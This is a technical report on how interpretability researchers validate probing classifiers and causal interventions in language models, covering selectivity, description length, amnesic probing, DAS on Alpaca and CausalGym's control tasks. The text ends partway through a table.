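Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the search for probes that cannot memorize. They start from the common description of probing as finding out how much information activations contain about a property, and give it its standard mathematical meaning. Let T be the tag and R the activation. The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits needed to specify the tag, and H(T | R) is the number still needed by someone who knows the activation. The mutual information is the difference:

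I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

No one can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe gives an upper bound on it. The probe assigns a probability to each tag, and its expected loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct tag) is never lower than H(T | R). Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information. A better probe has a lower loss, which brings the bound closer to the true value. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe they can train, and whether the activations encode the structure or the probe has learned the task is a false dichotomy.

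The same framework also has a more awkward implication. If no two sentences produce identical activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's syntax as the sentence itself. They cannot contain more because they are computed from the sentence, and by the data-processing inequality, a computation on some data cannot add information about anything else. They contain no less because the sentence can in principle be recovered from them. Pimentel and colleagues consider the assumption that activations are distinct mild, since activations are vectors of real numbers and exact coincidences are vanishingly unlikely. Under this assumption, BERT, the transformer they studied, contains exactly as much information about parts of speech as the raw text, and so does an untrained network that keeps all sentences distinct.

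An encrypted sentence contains the same information as the original, because anyone with the key can restore it, but a linear probe could not extract that information. Researchers who care about the difference between the two sentences are asking about something other than mutual information. Preferring simple probes may still be sensible, but it needs a different justification.

Pimentel and colleagues also have narrower objections to control tasks. They argue that giving every word one fixed label removes ambiguity, which is a large part of what makes tagging a linguistic problem. They also see no reason to penalize memorization, since people have to memorize words to learn a language.

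### Control functions and the equivalence claim

Their alternative keeps the real labels and degrades the activations. A control function c replaces each activation with a vector that depends only on the word, and so removes the context. The gain is the information lost in the replacement:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much more information a multilingual version of BERT gives about a word's part-of-speech tag than fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, in eleven languages. They trained 50 MLP probes for each estimate and kept the one with the lowest loss on validation data. In English, a word's tag has an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, and the best probe on fastText left 0.39. The gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. For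 labeling the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context, BERT beat fastText in all eleven, by at most 12%.

These figures are a useful measure of how much context helps, but they do not measure information alone. The true gain can never be negative, yet the estimate for parts of speech in Turkish was −0.13 bits, which Pimentel and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training a good probe on limited data. Their other control function, which gives each word its own trainable vector, has the same problem. The vector identifies the word just as fastText does, so in theory it should leave the same uncertainty. In English it left 0.64 bits, compared with 0.39 for fastText, and this gap is larger than BERT's gain over fastText. Even in experiments designed to estimate information, much of the variation reflects how easily a probe can learn from the vectors.

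Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's dichotomy and argue that the two kinds of control are equivalent. They split the probe's loss into three parts:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the gap between the probe's predicted probabilities and the true ones. The loss can be low because I(T; R) is large, meaning the activations are informative, or because KL is small, meaning the probe has learned the task well. The distinction between the two is therefore meaningful even in information-theoretic terms. They then measure selectivity as the control loss minus the real loss, and find that it estimates I(T; R) with almost the same error terms as the estimated gain.

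The derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations. Hewitt and Liang's labels are not, because each label depends on the word and the activations encode the word. If the labels were independent, no probe could beat guessing on new sentences, but the probes on ELMo reached 71 to 93% accuracy. The assumption doesn't change how probes rank on one set of activations, since the term it affects is constant there, but it does change what selectivity means. A perfect probe with enough training data would learn the control labels completely, and its selectivity would be about zero or slightly negative, however informative the activations were. Selectivity is positive only because real probes are limited, so it cannot be an estimate of the information in the activations.

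The experimental support for the equivalence is also weak. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked probes from more than 10,000 configurations by both criteria and report rank correlations of 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. They describe this as high agreement because the correlations are about as large as those between accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion, but those are only 0.06 to 0.18. The more natural conclusion is that a ranking of probes depends heavily on the score used.

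### Measuring ease of extraction

Selectivity and the preference for simple probes both concern how easily a probe can extract a property. Pimentel and colleagues accept this reading of Hewitt and Liang's work and end by urging researchers to define ease of extraction properly. They point out that the number of layers in a probe is an inadequate measure, because an MLP with a single hidden layer can represent almost any function if the layer is wide enough.

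Voita and Titov's measure is one such definition. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe predicts the labels well, she can send the probe and then correct its mistakes with few more bits. The description length is the total number of bits she sends, including those for the probe. A probe that has memorized thousands of labels may be accurate, but it takes many bits to send.

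There are two ways of calculating the total. The variational code adds the bits needed for the probe's weights to those needed for the labels, and trains the probe to minimize the sum. The online code never sends the weights. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a model, both sides train the same probe on them, and she uses its predictions to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels, t₁ labels in the first block, and pᵢ for the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the next one, the length is

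L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(next block)

A probe that needs few examples predicts well early, which keeps the total low. The table shows the results, in thousands of bits, for the two-layer MLP with the variational code.

| ELMo activations | Accuracy: real task | Accuracy: control task | Description length: real task | Description length: control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
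| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

On the word vectors, the probe is more accurate with random tags than with real ones, so selectivity is −2.6. Description length still separates the tasks, because the random tags take 1.6 times as many bits. The online code also separates them, with a length of 173 for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with probes of ten sizes and depths. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real tags for all ten.

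The control column also confirms that the activations affect the control task. With the same probe and the same kind of labels, the number of bits needed to describe the control labels more than doubles between the word vectors and the second layer, as words become harder to identify. This helps explain why two measures disagree about which layer of ELMo represents parts of speech better. Selectivity is higher for the second layer, but the real tags take fewer bits to describe from the first (85, compared with 103 from the second). The two results are compatible because selectivity also rises when words are harder to recognize, even if tags are no easier to extract.

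Another definition uses V-information, which replaces the best conceivable predictor in the formula for mutual information with the best one from a chosen family V, such as all linear probes. *Conditional probing* (2021) adopts it because V-information can change under transformations that keep inputs distinct, while mutual information cannot. For example, encrypting a sentence would reduce V-information for a linear probe to almost nothing but leave mutual information unchanged. The method measures how much the activations add for a probe that already has a baseline, such as the word vectors. This can detect a contribution that a direct comparison of scores would miss. Activations that help only with ambiguous words might score lower than word vectors on their own, since most words are unambiguous, but still supply the information the word vectors lack.

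Both definitions answer the information-theoretic objection, since a network can make a property easier to extract without adding information. But the answer depends on the choice of probe, and the mathematics does not determine which probe is right. The same problem has since arisen for alignment maps, the functions that translate activations into the variables of a hypothesized algorithm. Also, even if a probe can extract a property easily, the network's later layers may not extract it. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) therefore uses V-information only as a preliminary check, then removes the encoding the probe found to see whether the model relies on it.

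### What high selectivity supports

The survey by Barez and colleagues still gives the traditional reading. It states that high selectivity indicates that "the probe succeeds because the representation genuinely encodes the target ...". Low selectivity means only that one cannot tell whether the probe has exploited something else. The survey recommends using description length and comparisons with random networks alongside selectivity.

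Its statement about low selectivity is sound, but its statement about high selectivity is too strong, even if "encodes" means only that a probe can easily extract the property. The claim would be trivial if "encodes" were meant in the information-theoretic sense, because nearly any activations encode everything in the input sentence.

A control task with random word labels rules out a probe that has only memorized a list of words and their labels, but not one that relies on some general feature correlated with the property. Suppose a probe labels words as past-tense verbs by detecting traces of the ending "-ed" in the activations. It would do well on the real tags and badly on the random ones, so its selectivity would be high even though it had detected spelling rather than tense. The survey also warns that a probe for parts of speech may be picking up word frequency, and measuring selectivity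 would not reveal that either.

A high score supports the more modest claim that the probe learns the real labels from these activations more easily than arbitrary labels for the same words. For ELMo's first layer, the linear probe's selectivity of 26 points and the much shorter description of the real tags than of the arbitrary ones both support this claim.

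## Early controls for interventions

A probing classifier may learn the task by itself. An intervention avoids this problem because the network still produces the answer. But a network responds to any activation a researcher gives it, including ones that never occur when it processes ordinary text, so swapping activations can produce the expected answer through a computation the network does not normally use.

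### How a swap can work by an unused route

In an invented network, each activation has three entries, h₁, h₂ and h₃. The activation is (−1, 0, −1) for a singular subject and (1, 0, 1) for a plural one. The later layers compute h₃ + 2h₂ and output "are" if the result is positive and "is" if it is negative. A nonzero h₂ would strongly affect the verb, but h₂ is zero for every sentence, so in normal operation h₃ alone determines the verb. The entry h₁ also encodes the subject's number, but the later layers don't use it.

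The table shows what happens when a researcher swaps one direction from a plural source into a singular base (0.71 stands for 1/√2).

| Direction | Activation after the swap | h₃ + 2h₂ | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 | are |
| (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (0, 1, −1) | 1 | are |
| (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) | (−1/3, 4/3, 1/3) | 3 | are |

The network uses the direction (0, 0, 1). Swapping along (0.71, 0.71, 0) leaves h₃ at its singular value, but the verb still changes because the swap reads grammatical number from h₁ and writes it into h₂. The direction that mixes all three entries has the largest effect, so a method trained on the output, such as DAS, would select it over the correct direction.

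Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such routes hidden pathways and argue that interventions often create the unusual activations that could trigger them. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r. A swap that takes the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) produces (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41r from the center. They measured the effect in real networks for three kinds of intervention, including a version of DAS. Each time, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than the natural ones were from each other.

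An unusual activation can be harmless, for instance if later layers ignore what is unusual about it. So neither the changed output nor the distance from natural activations shows whether a swap used the network's own mechanism. Researchers have used controls to try to rule out other explanations.

### Four things a control can replace

These controls differ in which part of the experiment they randomize or replace.

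| Part replaced | What the researcher does | What a high control score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Swaps or removes random directions | Any change of this size has the same effect |
| Network | Runs the method on random weights | The method needs nothing that the network has learned |
| Position | Intervenes at a token that lacks the information | The method can steer the output from anywhere |
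| Output labels | Trains the method to produce unrelated words | The method can attach the distinction to any answer |

Hewitt and Liang's control task replaces the labels. Probing studies already commonly replaced the network, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) applied that control to methods that highlight the parts of an input that matter most to the output. For the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a gradient-based explanation is the pair (w₁, w₂), so new weights should give a new explanation. The study randomized the weights of whole networks and of single layers and compared the resulting maps with the originals. Some well-known methods failed because their maps did not depend on the weights or the training data, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024).

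### Removing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes a property from a network's activations and measures how much worse the network then performs its task. They used BERT. If BERT relies on information about parts of speech to predict words, removing that information should lower its accuracy.

The removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), starts by training a linear classifier to predict the property. It deletes the classifier's directions from every activation, trains another classifier on what remains, and repeats these steps until a new classifier is no more accurate than always predicting the most common label. This can take many rounds, each deleting up to one direction per class.

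Deleting that many directions might damage the network, whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. In another control, they restored the deleted property by attaching a vector for the correct label to each altered activation and retraining the final word-prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that one property is enough to explain the damage.

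The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent when it can see the word it has to name. Without any intervention it is 94.

| Property | Directions deleted | Property deleted | Random directions deleted | Label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
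| Start of phrase | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

The clearest result is for the 12 coarse parts of speech. Deleting this information lowers BERT's accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for random directions, and restoring the label brings accuracy back. A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet deleting information about phrase boundaries doesn't lower BERT's accuracy. That information can be decoded from BERT's last layer but is evidently not used there, at least not in a linear form.

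For dependency labels, the controls imply that the deletion also removed much other information. Random deletion alone accounts for 82 of the 87 points of lost accuracy, and restoring the label recovers only part of the loss. The true shortfall is even larger, because adding labels and retraining raises accuracy by 3 to 4 points even on intact activations.

Elazar and colleagues call the restoration test a control over selectivity, and warn readers not to confuse it with Hewitt and Liang's measure. The test borrows the idea that a result should be specific to the property under study, but it doesn't use an arbitrary task or subtract one score from another. In this report's terms, it tests side-effect selectivity, the degree to which an intervention leaves other properties unchanged.

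Elazar and colleagues also tried Hewitt and Liang's control task, giving each word a random tag and using INLP to delete whatever predicted those tags. BERT's accuracy fell more slowly than when they deleted the real property, but faster than when they deleted random directions. They consider the control task unsuitable here because a classifier can learn random tags only by recognizing words. INLP therefore ends up deleting word identity, which BERT needs for predicting words.

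### When the random control does more damage

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the six properties. For the 45 tags, INLP needed 765 directions, up from 585 in the original experiment. Accuracy fell to 14.6% when they deleted the property and to 4.9% when they deleted random directions. Random deletion also lowered accuracy more for dependency labels. Only the 12 coarse tags still passed the control.

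Much of this reversal probably comes from how the control counts directions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also ran a version in which BERT cannot see the word, and there INLP deleted 900 directions for the 45 tags. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so these directions must overlap, and deleting them removed just 440 independent dimensions. Nine hundred random directions cover the whole space, so the control erases the entire activation, which is far more than the intervention it is meant to match.

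In a similar case from the original study, Elazar and colleagues deleted 820 directions for dependency labels with the word masked. Accuracy was 4.67% whether the deleted directions were targeted or random.

The control is informative again for methods that delete fewer directions. Mean projection computes one direction per class, from the difference between that class's average activation and the average of the rest. With 45 tags, deleting these directions lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, while deleting 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. After Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the labels, accuracy was 96.8%. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, also passed both controls. These figures come from single runs, but the gaps are large.

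### Price ranges in Alpaca

DAS, unlike amnesic probing, lets a researcher check each intervention against a specific predicted answer. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. The prompt gives a price range and an amount, and Alpaca has to answer "yes" if the amount lies in the range and "no" otherwise, which it does correctly 85% of the time.

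One algorithm for this task checks whether the amount is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and answers "yes" if both are true. Suppose the base has a range of $2.50 to $7.50 and an amount of $1.50, while the source has a range of $3.50 to $8.50 and an amount of $9.50. The answer to both is "no". But the base amount fails only the lower-bound check, which the source amount passes, so if the source's result for that check replaces the base's, the algorithm predicts "yes". A swap that merely copied the source's answer would give "no".

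Wu and colleagues used a version called Boundless DAS, which learns both the rotation and how many coordinates to swap. The rotation matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, or 16.8 million entries, and they trained it on 20,000 examples. They tested four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly.

| Hypothesized algorithm | Highest IIA |
|---|---|
| Check the lower bound as a separate step | 0.90 |
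| Check both bounds as separate steps | 0.86 |
| Compute the midpoint of the range and the distance from it | 0.70 |
| Store the range as a single unit | 0.72 |

Each figure is the maximum over layers and token positions, from the best of three training runs, so all four are somewhat optimistic. The network and the training method were the same for all four algorithms, so the two low scores are evidence that Boundless DAS could not fit just any algorithm to Alpaca. Even these two scores were above the baseline with a random rotation, which is about 0.60.

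### A random rotation and an earlier token

When the paper's reviewers asked whether IIA was well calibrated, Wu and colleagues added several checks. They first replaced the learned rotation with a random one, keeping the learned number of coordinates. This lowered IIA for the two-bound algorithm from 0.83 to 0.53 at layer 10 and token position 75, where Alpaca seems to have finished checking the bounds.

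Comparing DAS with a random rotation rules out a high score that comes only from the balance of "yes" and "no" answers, or from swapping so many coordinates that any choice would do. The comparison provides little evidence about the flexibility of DAS, because the random rotation is not trained. We would expect 16.8 million trained numbers to do better than 16.8 million random ones. Testing that flexibility requires measuring how well a trained rotation does when there is nothing to find.

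The position control comes closer to answering it. Wu and colleagues also trained Boundless DAS at the token just before the first digit of the amount. Alpaca has not yet processed the amount at that token, so the activation cannot contain the result of either check. The two successful algorithms scored well at a few layers and positions and close to the baseline elsewhere. If the method could produce any answer from any activation, the scores would have been much more even.

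But the position control is easy to pass because it uses a token that lacks the information. In the invented network, the misleading swap needed one entry that carried the number and another that affected the verb. Before the amount appears, no entry can carry the number, so the swap fails even if the later layers are easy to steer. The control therefore rules out success without the information, but not success with information that the network itself ignores.

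### A network with random weights

For the next check, Wu and colleagues ran the method on the first layer of a LLaMA-7B with random weights. This network gets almost none of the price questions right, because it hasn't been trained to answer "yes" or "no". After the method was trained on this network, IIA ranged from 0% to 69%, depending on the token. Always giving the most common answer would score 66%.

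Wu and colleagues explain that at the tokens near 66%, the swap had made "yes" or "no" likely without distinguishing between them. The highest score, 69%, is only weak evidence of anything more, because it is the best of several results and the standard error with 1,000 test examples is about 1.5 points. Still, the method had raised the score from almost nothing to 66% in a network that had learned nothing, so an IIA score means little unless it is compared with the score for always giving the most common answer.

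Geiger and colleagues had run a similar test in the original DAS paper. They trained DAS to control the answers of untrained networks, which performed at chance when judging whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation. IIA did not improve in small networks, but it rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A very wide random layer computes so many different functions of its input that some will be useful by accident, and DAS can search for them.

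Geiger and colleagues conclude that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". Their results on small networks support this, but their results on wide networks show that it depends on network size. Wu and colleagues likewise expect accidental successes of this kind to be more likely in very large models. These results are for linear maps, and non-linear maps can do much better on a random network.

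One random network is also a small sample. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a significance test. A researcher runs the method on B randomized networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

If 19 random networks all score lower than the trained one, p is 1/20, or 0.05. With only one random network, p cannot fall below 0.5. The gap between 0.86 on Alpaca and 0.69 on the random LLaMA is suggestive, but the experiment does not show how much scores vary between random networks.

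Comparing a trained network with random networks, however many, does not test whether a swap works through pathways that the trained network does not normally use. A trained network has later layers, absent in a random network, that turn certain activations into "yes" and others into "no". A swap can exploit these layers whether or not the network normally sends that information through them. The comparison shows that the score depends on training, but it cannot separate the mechanism the network uses from the unused pathways, because training produces both.

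### Transfer to new settings

Wu and colleagues most emphasized whether an alignment still works after the prompt changes. They trained one on a fixed range of $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it on a range of $2.51 to $5.51. The highest IIA was 0.94 on the training range and 0.95 on the test range. For the two-bound algorithm, adding an irrelevant sentence such as "Koalas start each day with a long nap" lowered the highest IIA only from 0.86 to 0.83. Asking for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no" also gave 0.83.

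The alignments from the random network scored 0% on all these tests, and again when moved to a second LLaMA-7B with different random weights. Wu and colleagues conclude that whatever structure DAS found in the random network arose by chance, and that the robustness checks "definitively clarify the situation".

Changing the prompt helps distinguish Alpaca from a random network, because Alpaca's alignment keeps working while an accidental one fails. Changing the answer words is especially informative, since a swap that only raised the probability of "yes" would not make Alpaca output "True". Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) did drop in the last few layers at the final token, where Alpaca seems to have combined the result of the checks with the word it is about to output.

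Moving an alignment to a second random network is much less informative, because there is no reason to expect two networks with different random weights to use the same directions. The 0% shows that the rotation depends on the particular weights and cannot produce the answers without them. But an alignment that correctly identified a real mechanism in Alpaca would presumably also fail on a model trained from a different random start.

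Transfer also doesn't show whether Alpaca uses the directions that DAS found. In the invented network, the misleading swaps work for every sentence, so they would transfer perfectly. Grant and colleagues added a penalty on unusual activations to the Alpaca experiment and kept the same accuracy with activations closer to the natural ones. That makes a hidden pathway less likely, though a smaller departure from the natural activations could still trigger one.

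### "Dog" and "give"

In the remaining check, Wu and colleagues replaced the output labels "yes" and "no" with "dog" and "give". They report that they could also find directions that shifted the probability to these words. Neither word is related to prices, so no mechanism for the task could explain the shift. It must come from DAS's freedom to search for directions that affect the output.

Wu and colleagues devote one sentence to the result with "dog" and "give" and report no IIA for it. It is therefore unclear whether the swap produced each word in the right cases or only made both more likely, as it had with "yes" and "no". Arora and colleagues later described the finding as a substantial causal effect, which is a stronger claim than Wu and colleagues made. However, Arora and colleagues saw something similar in Pythia-1B, where DAS had a measurable effect even before training began. The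 control task in *CausalGym* reuses these two words, and every method has to produce them in a trained network.

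## A control task for interventions and what it changed

Arora and colleagues ran the control with "dog" and "give" for every method, task and model in *CausalGym* (ACL 2024). Before the correction, DAS had the highest average score at every model size, usually by a factor of two or three. After the correction, a linear probe scored higher than DAS in six of the nine models.

### Sentence pairs with two possible answers

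Of the 29 tasks, 28 come from SyntaxGym, a 2020 collection of tests of whether language models follow English grammar. The other, which tests whether "he" or "she" fits a name, is new. SyntaxGym compares grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones and has fewer than 50 items per test. An interchange intervention needs two grammatical sentences that call for different next words, and training needs hundreds of such pairs. Arora and colleagues therefore kept the grammatical versions, cut each sentence off just before the word to be predicted, and turned the items into templates. They filled each template's slots with words from different items, and the two sentences in a pair differ in only one slot.

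| Group | Tasks | Example of a pair and its two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 4 | The guard / guards that hated the manager → is / are |
| Licensing | 7 | No / The consultant that has helped the taxi driver has → ever / never |
| Garden paths | 6 | While the students dressed, / dressed the comedian → was / for |
| Gross syntactic state | 4 | While the / The lawyers lost the plans → they / full stop |
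| Long-distance dependencies | 8 | I know that / what the uncle grabbed → him / full stop |

Licensing concerns words such as "ever" and "themselves", which need something earlier in the sentence to permit them. Garden-path sentences are easy to misread at first, and the comma prevents this. The gross syntactic state tasks depend on whether a main clause is still to come. In a long-distance dependency, a word such as "what" leaves a gap later in the sentence, where "him" would otherwise appear.

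The nine networks are from the Pythia series and range from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They were all trained on the same data in the same order, so differences between them mostly reflect size. On average, the smallest ranks the right answer higher in 62% of cases and the largest in 89%, compared with 50% for guessing.

For each task, Arora and colleagues sampled 200 sentence pairs and used each pair in both directions, so that each sentence served as the base once, giving 400 training pairs. They made 100 test examples from 50 further pairs in the same way, and no test sentence occurs in the training set.

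### Seven directions

The seven methods differ only in how they choose the direction for the swap.

| Method | How it chooses the direction |
|---|---|
| DAS | Trains it so that the swap produces the source's answer |
| Linear probe | Takes the weights of a classifier that separates the two classes of activations |
| Difference in means | Subtracts one class's average activation from the other's |
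| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | Multiplies the difference in means by the inverse covariance matrix of the activations |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Takes the direction in which the activations vary most |
| k-means | Sorts the activations into two clusters without using labels and subtracts the cluster centers |
| Random | Draws a random vector |

Arora and colleagues chose the probe's settings on separate development data, based on how well swaps along its weights moved the output. A penalty on large weights accounted for much of the improvement, raising the probe's score on Pythia-70M from 1.72 to as much as 2.70. For larger models, they trained probes with two strengths of penalty and reported the better result. They also tuned the learning rate of DAS, but DAS needed little tuning to score well, reaching 7.21 on Pythia-70M after 25 training steps.

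LDA did only slightly better than a random vector, even though it uses the class labels. A plausible cause is its inverse covariance matrix, which magnifies directions in which the activations vary little. The least-squares probe for birth years also magnified such directions.

### Scoring a swap

The log odds-ratio compares the network's preference between the two answers before and after the swap. Write y_b and y_s for the answers that fit the base and the source, p for the network's probabilities on the base sentence, and p* for its probabilities after the swap:

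log odds-ratio = ln [ p(y_b) / p(y_s) × p*(y_s) / p*(y_b) ]

Suppose the base is "The author near the senators" and the network gives "is" a probability of 0.6 and "are" 0.1. After a swap with "The authors near the senators", "is" has 0.1 and "are" has 0.5. "Is" was 6 times as likely as "are", and now "are" is 5 times as likely as "is", so the odds have moved by a factor of 30. The score is the natural log of that factor, about 3.4. A swap with no effect scores 0, and one that moves the odds the wrong way scores below 0.

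Unlike IIA, the log odds-ratio has no upper limit. IIA counts a pair as a success once "are" is more likely than "is", but the log odds-ratio keeps growing as "is" becomes less likely. A method that shifts the probabilities further than is needed to change the prediction therefore scores higher on the log odds-ratio.

Each swap takes place at one layer and one region, a slot of the template such as the subject or the preposition. Arora and colleagues average the log odds-ratio over the test examples, take the best region in each layer, and average over the layers:

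overall score = (1/L) Σ_ℓ max_r [average log odds-ratio at layer ℓ, region r]

L is the number of layers. Taking the best region makes sense because the information may move between words from layer to layer. A method scores well if it finds an effective direction somewhere in every layer. Choosing the best region using the test examples biases the score upward, but the bias must be small because random directions still average only 0.01 to 0.05.

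### The same sentences with arbitrary answers

For the control task, Arora and colleagues kept the sentences and their division into two classes but replaced the two correct answers with "_dog" and "_give", where the underscore stands for a space. In the gender task, for example, the correct answer after "John walked because" becomes "dog", and the correct answer after "Jane walked because" becomes "give". Their published code runs the control as a separate experiment, retraining every method at each layer and region, although only DAS uses the answer words to choose its direction.

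The control differs from Hewitt and Liang's because, according to a footnote, the answers in *CausalGym* already depend on the types of the input words. The footnote doesn't elaborate, but the licensing task with "No" and "The" illustrates the difficulty. Hewitt and Liang draw a label independently for each of thousands of word types, but only two types matter in the licensing task. If "No" and "The" were each independently assigned "dog" or "give" with equal probability, they would receive the same answer half the time, which would leave nothing to swap. The other half of the time they would receive different answers, and the sentences would fall into exactly the same classes as in the real task.

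Hewitt and Liang's control task keeps the set of possible answers and assigns words to them arbitrarily. *CausalGym* instead keeps the words in their original classes and gives each class an arbitrary answer. Tasks with many nouns would allow a control closer to Hewitt and Liang's, with an answer drawn separately for "author", "authors", "guard" and "guards" so that the classes no longer followed grammatical number, but Arora and colleagues used one design throughout.

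In the invented example, the control answer is "dog" for a singular subject and "give" for a plural one. Both words are very unlikely after "The author near the senators". The table gives their probabilities as base answer / source answer.

| Task | Before the swap | After the DAS swap | DAS score | After the probe swap | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real (is / are) | 0.6 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.5 | ln 30 = 3.40 | 0.2 / 0.4 | ln 12 = 2.48 |
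| Control (dog / give) | 0.0002 / 0.0001 | 0.01 / 0.05 | ln 10 = 2.30 | 0.0002 / 0.0001 | ln 1 = 0 |
| Difference | | | 1.10 | | 2.48 |

DAS has the higher score on the real task but the lower selectivity. Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing the factors, so a selectivity of 1.10 means the odds changed by a factor three times as large on the real task as on the control task (30 against 10).

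The average control score is positive only if the swap shifts the network towards "give" for plural sources and towards "dog" for singular ones. Making both words more likely does not by itself raise the score, because only their ratio counts. Always favoring "give" does not raise the average either, because each test pair also occurs with base and source exchanged, and the two effects cancel. The network does not have to output either word, and in the example "give" still has a probability of only 5%.

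Selectivity in the benchmark is the difference between the two scores at each site, aggregated as before:

selectivity = (1/L) Σ_ℓ max_r [real score at (ℓ, r) − control score at (ℓ, r)]

The region with the largest difference may not be the one with the highest real score. Suppose that in one layer DAS scores 9 at the subject, with a control score of 8, and 5 at the last word, with a control score of 1. For that layer, the overall score uses the 9 at the subject, while selectivity uses the difference of 4 at the last word. A method's two published numbers can therefore measure different directions.

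### DAS loses its lead

The table gives averages over all 29 tasks for the three best methods.

| Pythia model | DAS: score | Probe: score | Difference in means: score | DAS: selectivity | Probe: selectivity | Difference in means: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 31M | 5.82 | 2.22 | 1.80 | 2.75 | 2.63 | 2.03 |
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
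| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 410M | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 1.4B | 9.58 | 3.48 | 3.06 | 2.99 | 4.08 | 3.21 |
| 2.8B | 8.88 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 2.57 | 4.15 | 3.31 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

At 6.9 billion parameters, the DAS score of 9.95 means the odds shift by a factor of about 21,000, compared with about 31 for the probe's score of 3.42. On selectivity, DAS drops to 2.48, behind the probe at 3.79 and the difference in means at 2.85. DAS leads on selectivity only up to 70 million parameters, where its 0.01 lead is effectively a tie. From 1.4 billion parameters upwards, it is also behind the difference in means. The other methods' scores hardly change when measured by selectivity. In the largest model, PCA goes from 1.81 to 1.50, k-means from 1.87 to 1.54, LDA from 0.27 to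 0.34 and random directions from 0.01 to 0.02.

The two DAS columns also give a lower bound on its control score. Selectivity uses the largest difference between the real-task and control scores in each layer, so the difference at the regions where DAS does best on the real task cannot exceed it. At those regions, the control score on the largest model must average at least 9.95 − 2.48 = 7.47. DAS can thus map a grammatical distinction to "dog" and "give" with at least three quarters of the log-odds effect it has on the right words. In the smallest model, the lower bound is 2.10 out of 3.94, or about half.

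The task with "No", "The", "ever" and "never" is an extreme case. Given inputs like "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has", Pythia-1B picks the right word 99% of the time. DAS scores 14.09 on this task, but its selectivity is only 2.02. The probe scores 7.14, and its selectivity is almost the same, at 7.12.

In the appendix, Arora and colleagues also report replacing the whole activation with the source's on the same task. This requires no training and scored 7.00, about the same as the probe. The DAS direction, a single dimension out of 2,048, scored 14.09, which means it changed the odds by a factor more than a thousand times larger than replacing the whole activation did.

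DAS can even score well on a task that the network fails. Pythia-14M gets the "ever" and "never" sentences right only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Replacing the whole activation scores only 0.10, so the difference between "No" and "The" at any one region has little effect on the network's output for this task. DAS still scores 5.50. Subtracting the control lowers this to 1.13, compared with 0.12 for the probe. Positive selectivity therefore doesn't prove that the network has a mechanism for the task, and in this case the control corrected too little.

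### Selectivity by kind of task

The averages hide large differences between kinds of sentence. Grouping the per-task results for the largest model gives the following.

| Group | DAS: score | Probe: score | DAS: selectivity | Probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 5.04 | 4.58 | 3.74 | 6.01 |
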